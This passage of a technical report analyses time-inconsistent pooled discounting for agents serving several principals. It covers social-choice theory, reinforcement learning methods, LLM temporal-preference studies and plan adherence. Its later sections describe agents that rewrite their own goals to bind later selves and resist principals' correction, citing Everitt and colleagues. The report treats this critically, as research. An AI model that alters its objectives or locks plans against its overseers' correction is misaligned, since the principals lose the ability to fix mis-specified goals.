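The second family is for planners that care about inequality. These planners give less weight to whoever has already enjoyed more. Suppose the ant has a discount factor of 0.9 and the grasshopper 0.5, and the planner starts with equal weights and a moderate aversion to inequality (λ = 1 in Hayashi's formula, with logarithmic utility). After the summer in the fable, the planner would give the ant 72% of the remaining unit, compared with 63% if both had eaten the same amount in summer.

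Equal weighting does not meet the requirement. A planner can treat the principals identically at the start, but to stay consistent it has to treat them differently afterwards. Hayashi accepts this, and says that principles of equal treatment make sense as judgments about the initial stage. His approach gives a better-organized answer to the question of why date 0 matters, but the answer still refers to date 0, which keeps its special role. He proves that, within these families, if people discount differently, any consistent rule must take account of what people have already enjoyed, how much time has passed, or both.

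Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, finds a related conflict even when everyone has the same time preferences. A rule that reduces inequality regardless of the past conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences and time consistency. Miyagishima argues that people bear some responsibility for their past choices, and proposes a form of equity that accounts for the past and is compatible with time consistency.

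Heal and Millner's objection that revising a plan rewards impatience is a more direct reason to keep the plan, and it applies equally at dates 0 and 1. It is strongest for bargains such as the one with a weight of 0.3, where the patient principal has already made its concessions and a reset cancels what it was due in return. It is weaker for the equal-weights plan, in which the patient principal never receives less than half, so the impatient principal can fairly reply that the first plan favoured patience from the start.

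### Renegotiating with one's later selves

A planner's successive selves can also renegotiate. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, and Asheim (1997) apply the idea to a single time-inconsistent planner. Heal and Millner point out that this requires imagining future selves taking part in today's bargaining, whereas in their own result all the parties are present.

In the stock example, the threat that everyone will draw one sixth after any departure can hold each planner to 11.5%, but it harms the planners who have to carry it out. After a departure, returning to 11.5% would be worth 9.4% more consumption to the next planner than the punishment. Every later planner would also prefer to return, so they will forgive the departure if they can agree to do so. A planner that expects forgiveness gains 1.2% by drawing a sixth, so the threat no longer deters anyone.

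Kocherlakota's concept excludes equilibria of this kind. It requires the planner's prospects to be equally good whatever its predecessors did, and selects the best equilibrium that meets this condition. *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) gives a method for computing such equilibria that covers four of Kocherlakota's five examples. Later work found that these equilibria can fail to exist when the problem has a state variable, such as a stock that runs down, so the concept may not determine what our planner would do.

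Asheim argues that Strotz and Pollak's problem needs a stricter solution than subgame perfection. He bases his refinement on Joseph Greenberg's theory of social situations, in which an objection to a plan counts only if it leads to a plan that people would also accept. The refinement applies both to one person's consistency over time and to a group's renegotiation-proofness.

Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, consider a dynasty of players and require a strategy to withstand joint deviations by several of them. This rules out any path that the players can sustain only by threatening to switch to something worse than an available alternative. But they show that in an important class of games, carefully designed punishments can allow many, and sometimes all, of the subgame-perfect paths to meet this requirement.

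A different threat in the stock example suggests how. Suppose that after a departure the next planner draws 22% once, and everyone then returns to 11.5%. The next planner prefers this to forgiving because it gets a large draw, so an offer to forgive no longer undermines the 11.5% rule. A planner that departs gains 1.2% from its own extra consumption but loses 1.5% from its successor's, so it would rather not depart. If the successor fails to draw 22%, the planner after it does so instead.

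Bargaining between selves removes some of the threats that support restraint, regardless of how the principals share the benefits. Bargaining between principals removes every inefficient plan, including the equilibrium in which each planner draws a sixth, since both principals would exchange it for the committed plan with a weight of 0.32 on the patient principal. That committed plan is not an equilibrium between selves, because a later planner that resets its weights would depart from it, but a principal who can refuse the change protects it.

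## Which behaviour do learning algorithms settle into when trained on pooled rewards?

The planners discussed so far knew their problem and solved it by calculation. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by acting, receiving rewards (numbers that score the results) and gradually adjusting its policy. Its designers need not decide whether it will be naive, sophisticated or committed. That depends on what the training algorithm compares when it adjusts the policy.

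Many algorithms keep a value estimate for each action, which is a guess at the total discounted reward that will follow from taking it. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards a target equal to the reward just received plus the discount factor times the estimate for the next situation. The agent can therefore learn from each step before the episode (one complete run through the task) ends.

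This method needs a constant discount factor, because today's value of all rewards from tomorrow on must be a fixed multiple of their value tomorrow. The pooled weights D(t) don't give a fixed multiple.

A designer can avoid the difficulty by scoring whole episodes, by keeping a separate estimate for each principal, or by replacing D(t) with one discount factor. The choice matters in the growing-prize example, where the prize is worth 1, 1.4, 1.96 and 2.744 at dates 0, 1, 2 and 3. The committed planner takes it at date 3, the naive one at date 2 and the sophisticated one at date 0. The table assumes that the agent explores enough to learn accurate estimates.

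| Training method | Value it gives to waiting at date 0 | Date it takes the prize | Actual pooled value at date 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score whole episodes from date 0 | 1.172 | 3 | 1.172 |
| One estimate per principal, for the policy the agent follows | 0.980 | 0 | 1.000 |
| One estimate per principal, for that principal's own best policy | 1.350 | 2 | 1.039 |
| A single discount factor of 0.7 | 0.980 | 0 | 1.000 |
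| A single discount factor of 0.833 | 1.588 | 3 | 1.172 |

### Scoring whole episodes

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, with some randomness, to the end of an episode and add up the discounted rewards to get a score. They make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. If the score weights each reward by D(t), with t counted from date 0, training pushes the agent towards the policy with the highest date-0 score. That policy is the committed plan, as long as the agent's choices can depend on the date.

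Suppose the agent starts with an even chance of taking the prize at each of dates 0, 1 and 2, and takes it at date 3 if it gets there. Taking the prize at date 0 scores 1 and waiting scores 1.043 on average, so training makes waiting more likely. The same happens at dates 1 and 2, so the agent learns to wait until date 3. Taking the prize at date 2 would score 0.039 more under the pooled objective with reset weights, but training never scores a choice from the viewpoint of date 2. The agent needs no lock or fine to keep to the plan, because its policy already contains it.

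Training can also get stuck early. If the agent starts with a 90% chance of taking the prize at date 1, waiting at date 0 scores only 0.99 on average. Training then makes the agent more likely to take the prize at date 0, so it reaches date 3 less often and has fewer chances to learn the value of holding out.

An agent that can see neither the date nor the size of the prize must use the same probability of taking it at every date. Its best policy is to take the prize immediately, for a value of 1.00. This is an example of Pitis's proof that agents with several discount factors need memory.

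Discounting rewards from the date of each action, rather than from date 0, turns this committed agent into a sophisticated one. Most implementations score an action only by the rewards that come after it, since earlier rewards just add noise. They should still discount those later rewards from date 0, but many use the shortcut of discounting from the date of the action. With a single discount factor, the shortcut changes only the size of the adjustment at each date, so it still favours the same action.

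When discount factors are pooled, the shortcut can favour a different behaviour. Compared with taking the prize, waiting at date 2 gives the patient principal 0.51 more and the impatient one 0.59 less. With the date-0 weights of 0.405 and 0.125, waiting is a net gain of 0.133. With the date-2 weights of one half each, it is a net loss of 0.039. The shortcut uses the date-2 weights, so it trains the agent to take the prize at date 2. Waiting at date 1 then becomes a mistake, and so, in turn, does waiting at date 0.

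### Estimating the policy that the agent follows

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of parts, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator adds up the parts' estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

The policy the whole agent learns depends on how its parts learn. The Sarsa algorithm builds its target from the next action the agent actually takes. Russell and Zimdars report that if every part uses Sarsa, the whole agent reaches the best overall policy. If every part instead uses Q-learning, which builds its target from the next action with the highest estimate, the whole agent ends up with a worse policy.

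Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give a short proof of a similar positive result in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. They call the parts advisors, and call the method in which each advisor scores the agent's actual policy "empathic". Because all the advisors share one discount factor, the proof can take it out of the weighted sum of their estimates and treat that sum as a single estimate that obeys the ordinary equation for an optimal policy.

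This step fails with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. At date 2, the agent averages the principals' estimates equally and takes the prize. At date 1, it weights the same estimates by 0.45 and 0.25, which favours waiting until date 3. The agent at date 1 would therefore prefer to wait at date 2, but its estimates correctly reflect that it will take the prize then.

The agent therefore takes the prize at date 1 and, by the same reasoning, at date 0. It has learned the Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, which is an equilibrium among its successive selves. The same learning process would find an optimum if everyone shared a discount factor.

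The agent may also fail to settle. In the repair example with a constant price and no deadline, neither always paying nor always waiting is an equilibrium. An agent that fully evaluates its current policy, switches to whatever looks best, and repeats will alternate between those two rules forever.

Laroche and colleagues point out another limit on the guarantee of convergence. Designers split a task into parts partly so that each part can work with only a little of the information about the situation. A part with so little information cannot predict what the whole agent will do next, so the guarantee no longer holds. They saw no failures to converge in their experiments, all of which used a shared discount factor.

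### Estimates that each assume control

Suppose instead that the agent keeps separate Q-learning estimates for the patient and impatient principals. It computes each principal's estimate as if that principal would make every later choice, then chooses actions by the average of the two.

| Date | Prize now | Waiting, patient principal's estimate | Waiting, impatient principal's estimate | Average | Agent |
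| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.000 (prize at date 3) | 0.700 (prize at date 1) | 1.350 | waits |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.223 (prize at date 3) | 0.980 (prize at date 2) | 1.601 | waits |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.470 (prize at date 3) | 1.372 (prize at date 3) | 1.921 | takes it |

The value of 1.350 at date 0 combines one estimate that assumes the prize is taken at date 3 with another that assumes it is taken at date 1. There is only one prize, and no plan for taking it is worth more than 1.172. This is an illusion of control, because each estimate would be correct if one principal were in sole charge, but neither is. The illusion disappears at date 2, when waiting leaves no further choices, and the agent takes the prize.

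The naive planner also takes the prize at date 2, but the plan it wrongly expects to keep is at least possible. The agent with two Q-learning estimates is more optimistic still, because it averages the values of the principals' separate best plans, and that average is always at least as high as the best average value that a single plan can achieve.

The difference affects its behaviour if the prize grows by 30% per period instead of 40%. The possible prizes are then 1, 1.3, 1.69 and 2.197, and the committed, naive and sophisticated planners all take the first. The agent with two Q-learning estimates values waiting at 1.126 at date 0. At date 1, it values waiting at 1.312 against a prize of 1.3. It finally takes 1.69 at date 2, which is worth 0.896 from date 0, so it does worse than any of the planners. (The patient principal doesn't mind, since it gets 1.37 instead of 1.)

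Laroche and colleagues call this method "egocentric". They say the agent should add up the advisors' values for each action before choosing the best one, but the method adds up the values of each advisor's own best action. It therefore overvalues situations in which the advisors disagree about what to do next.

At worst, the agent never does anything. Suppose the patient principal wants one errand done and the impatient principal wants another. Each errand is worth 1 to the principal who wants it and nothing to the other, and the episode ends after either is done. Doing an errand is therefore worth 0.5 to the pool. The agent values waiting at 0.7, the average of its estimates for the patient principal (0.9) and the impatient one (0.5), because each estimate assumes that principal's own errand will be done next. The agent faces the same choice at every later date, so it waits forever and neither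 principal gets anything.

Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. Their advisors share a discount factor, and with two equal rewards the agent is stuck whenever that factor is above one half. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because waiting looks strictly better than acting. Disagreement among the advisors can therefore produce the illusion without impatience.

One test of the methods used Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two randomly moving ghosts. The agent gets 1 for each fruit and loses 10 when a ghost touches it, and every possible fruit has its own advisor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent goes to the middle of the maze and stays there until a ghost comes close. This agent barely beats a simple baseline.

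With a discount factor of 0.4, it plays almost perfectly and tends to finish about 20 turns sooner than the empathic agent, which uses 0.9 and is also near-optimal. But a low discount factor makes distant fruit hard to detect when rewards are noisy. The empathic agent did better even when the noise in its rewards had 100 times the variance.

They also prove that no attractors arise if rewards are never negative, the agent can undo any move, outcomes are certain, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions to move in, the limit is one third. Lowering the discount factor to meet the limit is reasonable when the factor is just a software setting. A planner that serves a principal whose discount factor is 0.9 cannot do this, because one third would misrepresent what that principal wants.

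In the "agnostic" method, each advisor evaluates actions as if every later action were equally likely. This method has no attractors, because all the advisors assume the same future, but it makes the agent too cautious. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent would not cross a bridge because a random walker might fall off. In the growing prize with a 40% growth rate, the method gives waiting at date 0 a value of 1.043, and the agent again takes the prize at date 2.

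### Many discount factors in one network

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained a single neural network to produce separate value estimates for the same reward (ten in their Atari experiments), each with its own discount factor. A weighted sum of these estimates approximates the hyperbolically discounted value of each action. In this report's terms, the agent serves several principals who want the same things and differ only in patience.

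The lemma that justifies the weighted sum applies to the values of a single policy, held fixed across all discount factors. The training method is standard Q-learning, which updates each estimate using the later action that looks best under that estimate's own discount factor. Fedus and colleagues don't specify which later action their updates use. If each estimate does use its own best action, the agent adds up the values of different policies, and the total can exceed what any single policy would deliver, like the 1.350 above.

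Their test of accuracy could not reveal this, because the agent makes only one decision in the test environment, Pathworld, so the estimates cannot conflict over later choices. The agent chooses among paths, where path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. When the agent's assumption about risk was right, the weighted sum had a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for any single discount factor they tried. When the actual risks followed a distribution of a different shape, the errors were 0.235 for the weighted sum and 0.266 for the best single factor.

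Fedus and colleagues build on Peter Sozou's 1998 interpretation of discounting as the chance of not surviving to collect a reward. A discount factor of 0.9 then means a 10% risk of not surviving each step. An agent that considers per-step risks of 10% and 50% equally likely expects to survive t steps with probability D(t), so it discounts exactly as the pooled planner does.

The two cases differ once time has passed. When D(t) comes from uncertainty about risk, an agent that survives one step has evidence that the risk is low. It should raise its probability for the 10% risk from 50% to 64%, and to 76% after two steps. The time-consistent planner carries these updated weights forward. In Fedus and colleagues' setting, nature draws one level of risk per episode, yet the agent applies its original weights in every situation, so it would ignore this evidence if it had to choose more than once.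 Resetting the weights is a mistake when D(t) comes from uncertainty about risk, but when it comes from pooling people, surviving to date 2 is no evidence about whose preferences should count.

The agent with hyperbolic discounting beat its baseline, an agent called Rainbow, in 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned all the estimates and acted on only one of them, with a fixed discount factor, did nearly as well. The gain therefore came from learning over several horizons, which seems to help the network represent the game. The experiment is weak evidence about how a pooled agent behaves, and its scores are out of date, since later agents have long since passed Rainbow's.

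### One averaged discount factor

The usual set-up gives the agent one reward and one discount factor. Designers get this set-up by default when they add the principals' rewards into a single number before training. The agent is then time-consistent and the standard convergence guarantees apply, but it optimizes a different objective from the pooled one.

A single discount factor of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, matches D(t) at date 1, but its powers then fall too quickly. At date 10 the pooled weight is 0.175 and 0.7^10 is 0.028, so the agent gives a benefit ten periods away less than a sixth of its proper weight. It would use 30% of the stock at each date, where the sophisticated planner uses 16.7%. No single factor reproduces the sophisticated planner's behaviour in both the stock and growing-prize problems. A factor of 0.833 matches that planner's use of the stock, but it makes the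 agent wait until date 3 to take the growing prize, which the sophisticated planner takes at date 0.

A small error in the average discount factor can also have a large effect. An agent takes the growing prize at date 0 if its factor is below 0.714 and waits until date 3 if it is above. Raising the patient principal's weight from 50% to 54% would push the average above 0.714.

An agent that discounts at the average of the principals' factors can even refuse a change that both principals want. Suppose someone offers both principals 0.47 more now, 1.4 less at date 1 and 1 more at date 2. The patient principal, with a factor of 0.9, values this change at 0.47 − 1.26 + 0.81 = 0.02, and the impatient one, with a factor of 0.5, values it at 0.47 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.02. Both want it, and so does a planner that pools their objectives. An agent with the average factor of 0.7 values it at −0.02 and refuses.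 This is a case of Jackson and Yariv's theorem, since 0.7 is neither principal's own factor.

Fedus and colleagues note that the size of the discount factor affects how stable training is, and that researchers often tune it like any other setting. The factor may therefore not be meant as an average. An agent could become more or less patient than its principals because a particular value kept training stable.

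### Algorithms that aim for the equilibrium

In the prize example, Sarsa-style estimates reach the equilibrium as a by-product. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, seek it directly for a wide range of time-inconsistent objectives with a final date. They say that nobody knew in what sense, if any, the policies of agents like Fedus and colleagues' were optimal. With the growing prize, the Q-learning version's date-2 choice matches neither the committed plan nor the equilibrium.

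Standard algorithms improve a policy step by step, relying on a theorem that a better action in one situation never makes the policy worse in another. The theorem fails under pooled discounting. Suppose the algorithm starts from the committed plan, which is worth 1.172 at date 0. The agent at date 2 improves its own position by taking the reward of 1.96, which lowers the value at date 0 to 1.039. The agent at date 1 responds by taking 1.4, which lowers the value at date 0 to 0.98. The agent at date 0 then takes the reward of 1.

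Lesmana and Pun therefore change what counts as an improvement. They count a new policy as better than an old one if, at each date, the new action does at least as well as the old one when the new policy is followed afterwards. Their algorithm, backward policy iteration, starts at the last date and works towards the first. At each date, it estimates the value of every action, assuming that the policy it has just updated is followed at later dates, and picks the best. No sweep makes the policy worse by this standard. They prove that the algorithm stops if the number of policies is finite, and that the policy it stops at is an equilibrium.

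The algorithm links the estimates for different dates with a correction. At date 3 the prize is worth 2.744, but the agent at date 2 values it at 1.921, so the algorithm subtracts 0.823 from the later value. To calculate the correction in general, it has to track what each later reward is worth from each date, which quickly becomes too much to store. For pooled objectives, it takes less storage to keep two constant-factor estimates, one for each principal, which together contain all the information needed.

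To make the general version practical, Lesmana and Pun derive approximate algorithms that learn from simulated experience, similar to Q-learning and to a method that trains a policy and a value estimate together. They test these algorithms on a standard investment problem in which the investor wants high average return and low variance. This investor is time-inconsistent even without discounting, because the investor at each date measures variance around a different expected outcome.

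They also argue that an agent acting for a person should prefer the equilibrium to the committed plan, because a changing environment can make the first plan obsolete. But a committed policy can specify what to do in every situation that the agent considered possible at the start, so ordinary randomness does not make it obsolete. Their argument applies to changes that the agent's model left out, and those would also make an equilibrium computed from the same model obsolete, unless the agent recomputed it.

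The algorithm has to sweep over dates one at a time, and later researchers have moved to continuous time, where there are no separate dates. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, describe progress there as very limited until recently. A 2023 method by Dai and co-authors covered only the mean-variance investor. In 2026, Huang and co-authors proved that repeated improvement converges for a broader class of problems, but only when the agent already knows how its environment works.

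Guo and colleagues drop that requirement. Their algorithm learns from observed trajectories and alternates between two stages. One stage improves the policy while holding the corrections fixed, which turns the problem into an ordinary consistent one. The other holds the policy fixed and updates the corrections to match what the policy would lead to.

The same idea works on the four dates of the prize. Suppose the agent initially expects to hold out until date 3. For each date of waiting, it subtracts the difference between how the next date's agent and today's agent value that outcome, which is 0.283 at date 0, 0.467 at date 1 and 0.823 at date 2. With these corrections fixed, each plan's score is the prize minus the corrections up to that date:

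| Round | Prize expected at | Score for date 0 | Score for date 1 | Score for date 2 | Score for date 3 | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | date 3 | 1.000 | 1.117 | 1.211 | 1.172 | date 2 |
| 2 | date 2 | 1.000 | 1.067 | 1.039 | 1.000 | date 1 |
| 3 | date 1 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.913 | date 0 |

After the third round, the agent takes the prize at date 0, and a further round does not change its policy. This final policy is the sophisticated one, although each round was an ordinary optimization problem.

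Guo and colleagues use policies that do not randomize, whereas earlier continuous-time methods usually added a bonus for randomizing, as Wang and colleagues did in their proof that equilibria exist. Their result that the bonus can shrink to zero does not cover portfolio problems, because an investor who buys more shares also takes on more noise.

The algorithm was tested on the mean-variance investor and on an investor who tracks a target and discounts at a non-constant rate. After 10,000 episodes, the policy and values it learned in the mean-variance problem closely matched the known solution. It also learned faster, more accurately and more stably than an algorithm that randomizes. But it was given formulas with the same form as the true solution and had to learn only the parameters, so the test shows less about problems whose solution is unknown. The convergence theorem covers only the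 updating of the corrections, and the evidence that the two stages converge together comes from the experiments.

In the tracking problem, with constant-rate discounting, which keeps preferences consistent, the ordinary version of the algorithm learned much the same policy in each training run. With discounting that makes preferences inconsistent, the policies varied notably more between independent runs. Two agents with identical preferences and the same training method may therefore act differently, even if their problem has only one equilibrium.

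## What would a deployed agent that plans as it goes do?

Training can build a committed plan into an agent's policy, but many agents plan while they work. A chess program, for example, searches ahead from the current position, makes one move, and searches again after the reply. If an agent like this uses the pooled objective to score the future at each step, counting time from that step, it follows the naive procedure, even though its designers did not intend it to.

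The search goes wrong because, at each future decision point, it picks the branch that scores best by today's weights. In the growing-prize example, the search at date 1 therefore plans for the agent to wait until date 3, but the search at date 2 starts from reset weights, and the agent takes the prize then.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) ran an agent of this kind in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or begin a six-step walk with a reward of 1,000 at the end and none on the way. It planned by Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. With constant-rate discounting, it never departed from its plans. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start walking. It never started the walk,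 and over 200 steps it collected a total reward of 792 out of a possible 33,000.

The setting is doubtful. Under the paper's printed discount formula, starting at once is worth 100 and starting a step later only 89, so an exact planner would have started at once. But pooled discounting can produce the same endless delay. Suppose the walk earns a single reward of 100 and the task then ends. For the equally weighted pair with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, starting at once is worth 31.09, starting one step later 31.35, and starting two steps later 31.11. At every step the agent plans to start at the next one, so it never starts, and the small rewards it collects forever are worth only 24.

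### Adding a model of the later self

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) illustrates the difference between naive and sophisticated planners with a walker who prefers a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way. Only the sophisticated walker foresees that she would stop at the shop once near it, so she can take another street.

A search program can do the same with a small change. At each future point, it picks the branch the later agent would pick using equal weights. It also keeps a separate value for each principal, as the sophisticated planner does with the stock. In the walking example, this agent starts within two steps. If it expects its next two selves to stay put and the third to start, waiting is worth 30.64, less than the 31.09 from starting now.

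A language model has no explicit decision rule to copy into such a search. Its choice next month will depend on its instructions, the rest of its context (the text it can see when it answers), and chance. It could estimate that choice by running a simulated session with the same instructions and an imagined future situation, but the simulated session would have to predict the sessions after it. If there is a final date, the agent can work backwards from the end, as in the three-date stock example, but it needs a fresh deliberation for each future point.

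### Sessions and memory

Suppose an assistant manages the shared stock for the two principals over many sessions. The model has no information about earlier sessions except what the surrounding software stores and shows it.

The agent first needs weights for its users' objectives. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with several principals needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, because single-user training does not supply one. Without a rule, the model may favour whoever writes more assertively or appears in a more frequent role. *Harness-MU* (2026), a control system for agents with several users, defines an objective with a utility function for each user and gives each user a fixed profile. If that profile includes the weights, every session starts from the same weights, so an agent whose users differ in patience will reset them each time.

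What the software stores therefore determines how the agent behaves. Suppose a session opens at date 3 with the 0.628 units left by the committed plan, or with a stock that an unexpected delivery has just restored to one unit.

| What the agent finds at date 3 | Draw from 0.628 units | Draw from 1 unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to weight the principals equally | 0.105 | 0.167 |
| The same, with the list of draws from date 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
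| The same, with the current weights of 85% and 15% | 0.071 | 0.113 |

The list commits the agent to particular actions, so it becomes a poor guide once something unplanned happens. The record of weights commits the agent to the date-0 objective, so the agent can still respond to the delivery. Careful wording can also keep the original weights. "Maximize the total as valued on 1 March" does this if the agent knows today's date, while "maximize the total from now on" resets them.

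The weights must also change with real time, not with the number of steps the assistant takes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes the discount factor that a prompt tells an agent to apply between bargaining rounds from the principal's own discounting over real time. A round between models takes seconds, while the real delay depends on things like human review and approval. If the assistant updated the stored weights at every step instead of every real period, the impatient principal's weight would fall from 50% to 0.3% in ten steps, perhaps within a minute.

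An agent may also promise to follow a plan without storing anything. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make promises they cannot keep in their deployment, and checks whether the agent wrote anything to the state it carries forward. If the assistant assures the patient principal that it will hold back the stock, but the next session sees only the original instructions, the assurance has no effect on the next draw.

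### How language models trade sooner against later

The current version of *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 language models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. Each model answered each question 20 times, with the order of the options swapped in half of the trials. The interest rate that best fitted a model's choices ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the prompt stated a single rate to apply, the 15 models tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time. So models of this generation, the newest from late 2025, can apply one person's discount rate when told what it is.

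Models seem less dependable when they must choose the weights. In another test, models assigned tasks to workers over 30 periods and were told to balance the company's revenue against equal pay, but not how much each mattered. Most of the 16 models struck a similar balance every time, but four did not. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 on a scale from equality to revenue. An assistant like that, with no stored weights, might favour a different principal in each session, which is worse than resetting to the same weights.

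Other studies find less orderly preferences. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 960 prompts each, offering $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely depending on its position in the list. Only leading commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose coherently in at least 95% of cases, and the smaller Claude models did so by a simple rule that broke down at longer horizons. On a standard questionnaire, the Qwen3 models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do.

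*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between money today and money after a delay, with sums of up to about $85. Most models, including some that reason at length before answering, did not show the expected pattern of more patience for larger premiums and shorter delays. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts stressing the future moved some reasoning models towards later rewards, but that the models only partly adapted to whom they were serving. The partial adaptation matters more for a pooled agent, which has to represent each principal's patience separately.

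*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, that a constant-rate curve fitted them poorly, and that the hyperbolic fit improved as models grew larger, though the analysis left out models without a consistent curve. An agent that applied a hyperbolic curve afresh at every date would reverse some of its plans. But the experiment tested preferences at one moment, so like Jackson and Yariv's laboratory study it is evidence against stationarity, and it does not show that any model reversed a choice.

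Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each minute whether to take a marshmallow worth 1 or keep waiting for a final reward of 2. In 19,200 runs, 12.5% of the agents gave in at once and 24.1% gave in at some point, so about 13% of those that waited at first gave in later.

Discounting alone cannot explain these late lapses, though they look like time inconsistency. The reward of 2 comes closer every minute while the alternative stays at 1, so any agent that prefers to wait at the start should prefer waiting more strongly later, whether it discounts at a constant rate or by D(t). Other features of the experiment had large effects. Agents were more likely to give in when they saw other agents' choices, or when a rule forced them to question themselves every minute. The prompts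 also gave the agents ages and cravings, and when Manakina and colleagues removed both, nearly all the agents waited. The test covers one small model, and its result is better evidence about sensitivity to prompts than about patience.

No published experiment appears to have given a language model two principals with different discount rates and asked it to choose again at a later date. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) lists eight recent studies of models' attitudes to time and describes none of them as pooling several people's preferences. The prediction that a language-model assistant will reset its weights therefore rests on how such assistants work and on the arithmetic above.

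### Do agents keep to their plans?

A stored plan commits an agent only if the agent follows it. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agents fix more software faults, and reminding them of the plan at intervals reduced violations. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from training. They did worse with a poor plan than with none, which suggests that agents follow plans closely enough to suffer from bad ones. Reminders may work in the same way for pooled objectives, by putting the earlier decision in front of the agent just before it chooses.

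*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that how much of a plan agents complete depends on the plan's size and on how many steps they are allowed. An unfinished plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent changed its mind, since the agent may have run out of steps.

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), software outside the model stored the agent's commitments while it played an interactive game. With this store, the agent abandoned none of its goals. Without it, the agent abandoned its goal in both of the runs where the measure applied. Two runs of one game can't establish a general rate, but they are consistent with the idea that the store, rather than the model, kept the agent committed.

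Agents can also lose sight of the objective itself, which is called goal drift and is different from applying the same objective with reset weights. *Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens and found that all its agents drifted to some degree under competing pressures. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents kept to their goal much better in a simulated trading task, but often continued the drift when they started from the records of a weaker agent that had drifted. A record of weights can pass on mistakes in the same way. If one session writes 58% instead of 85%, later sessions will use the wrong weight.

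### Why a sophisticated agent might restrict itself

A sophisticated planner would accept some loss to bind its successors, and software agents may have unusual ways to do so, such as editing their own instructions or code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which predates language-model agents, proved that, in its model, a self-modifying agent would not choose to change its goals or the way it discounts time.

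Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, explained that what an agent that plans as it goes will do depends on how it values the future. In their model, each action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the goals or policy it will have at the next step. They compared three ways an agent might value the future.

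| Agent | Goals by which it judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does with the power to change itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Its present one | Adopts goals that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Its present one | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | The one it will actually have | Keeps its goals and resists correction |

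The ignorant agent resembles the naive planner, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goals.

Their proof assumes one constant discount factor, so an agent with the same formula tomorrow will agree with today's agent. Under pooled discounting, if the agent copies "weight both principals equally from now on" into its next self, the next self will have the same formula but rank plans differently. To preserve today's ranking, the agent has to rewrite the formula to carry the weights forward. The wish to preserve its current ranking, which keeps an ordinary agent from altering its goals, therefore gives this agent a reason to alter them.

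After the change, the agent has no reason to change itself again, and by its new standards, restoring the old formula would be a loss. The impatient principal, who lost influence in the change, might well want to restore it.

A deployed language-model agent usually can't rewrite its own network, but it may be able to commit itself to a plan by leaving a note for later sessions, giving up its permission to release the stock, or signing a contract with a penalty. None of the experiments above shows an agent doing this to protect a pooled plan. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had changed, but its results do not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

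### Who should hold the commitment?

If an agent cannot revise its plan, its principals cannot correct that plan either. Everitt and colleagues raise this as a drawback of their realistic agent, which will resist its designers' attempts to fix goals they originally specified wrongly.

Suppose the agent has locked itself into waiting for the growing prize, and at date 2 the principals discover that the patient principal's discount factor is 0.6, not the recorded 0.9. Waiting for 2.744 is then worth 1.646 to that principal and 1.372 to the impatient one, so both would rather take 1.96 now, but the locked agent still waits.

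The principals could hold the commitment themselves. The agent would be able to read the record of the plan and its weights but not edit it, and the record would change only if both principals agreed. At date 2 the three arrangements work out as follows, assuming a naive agent where the agent is free to change the plan:

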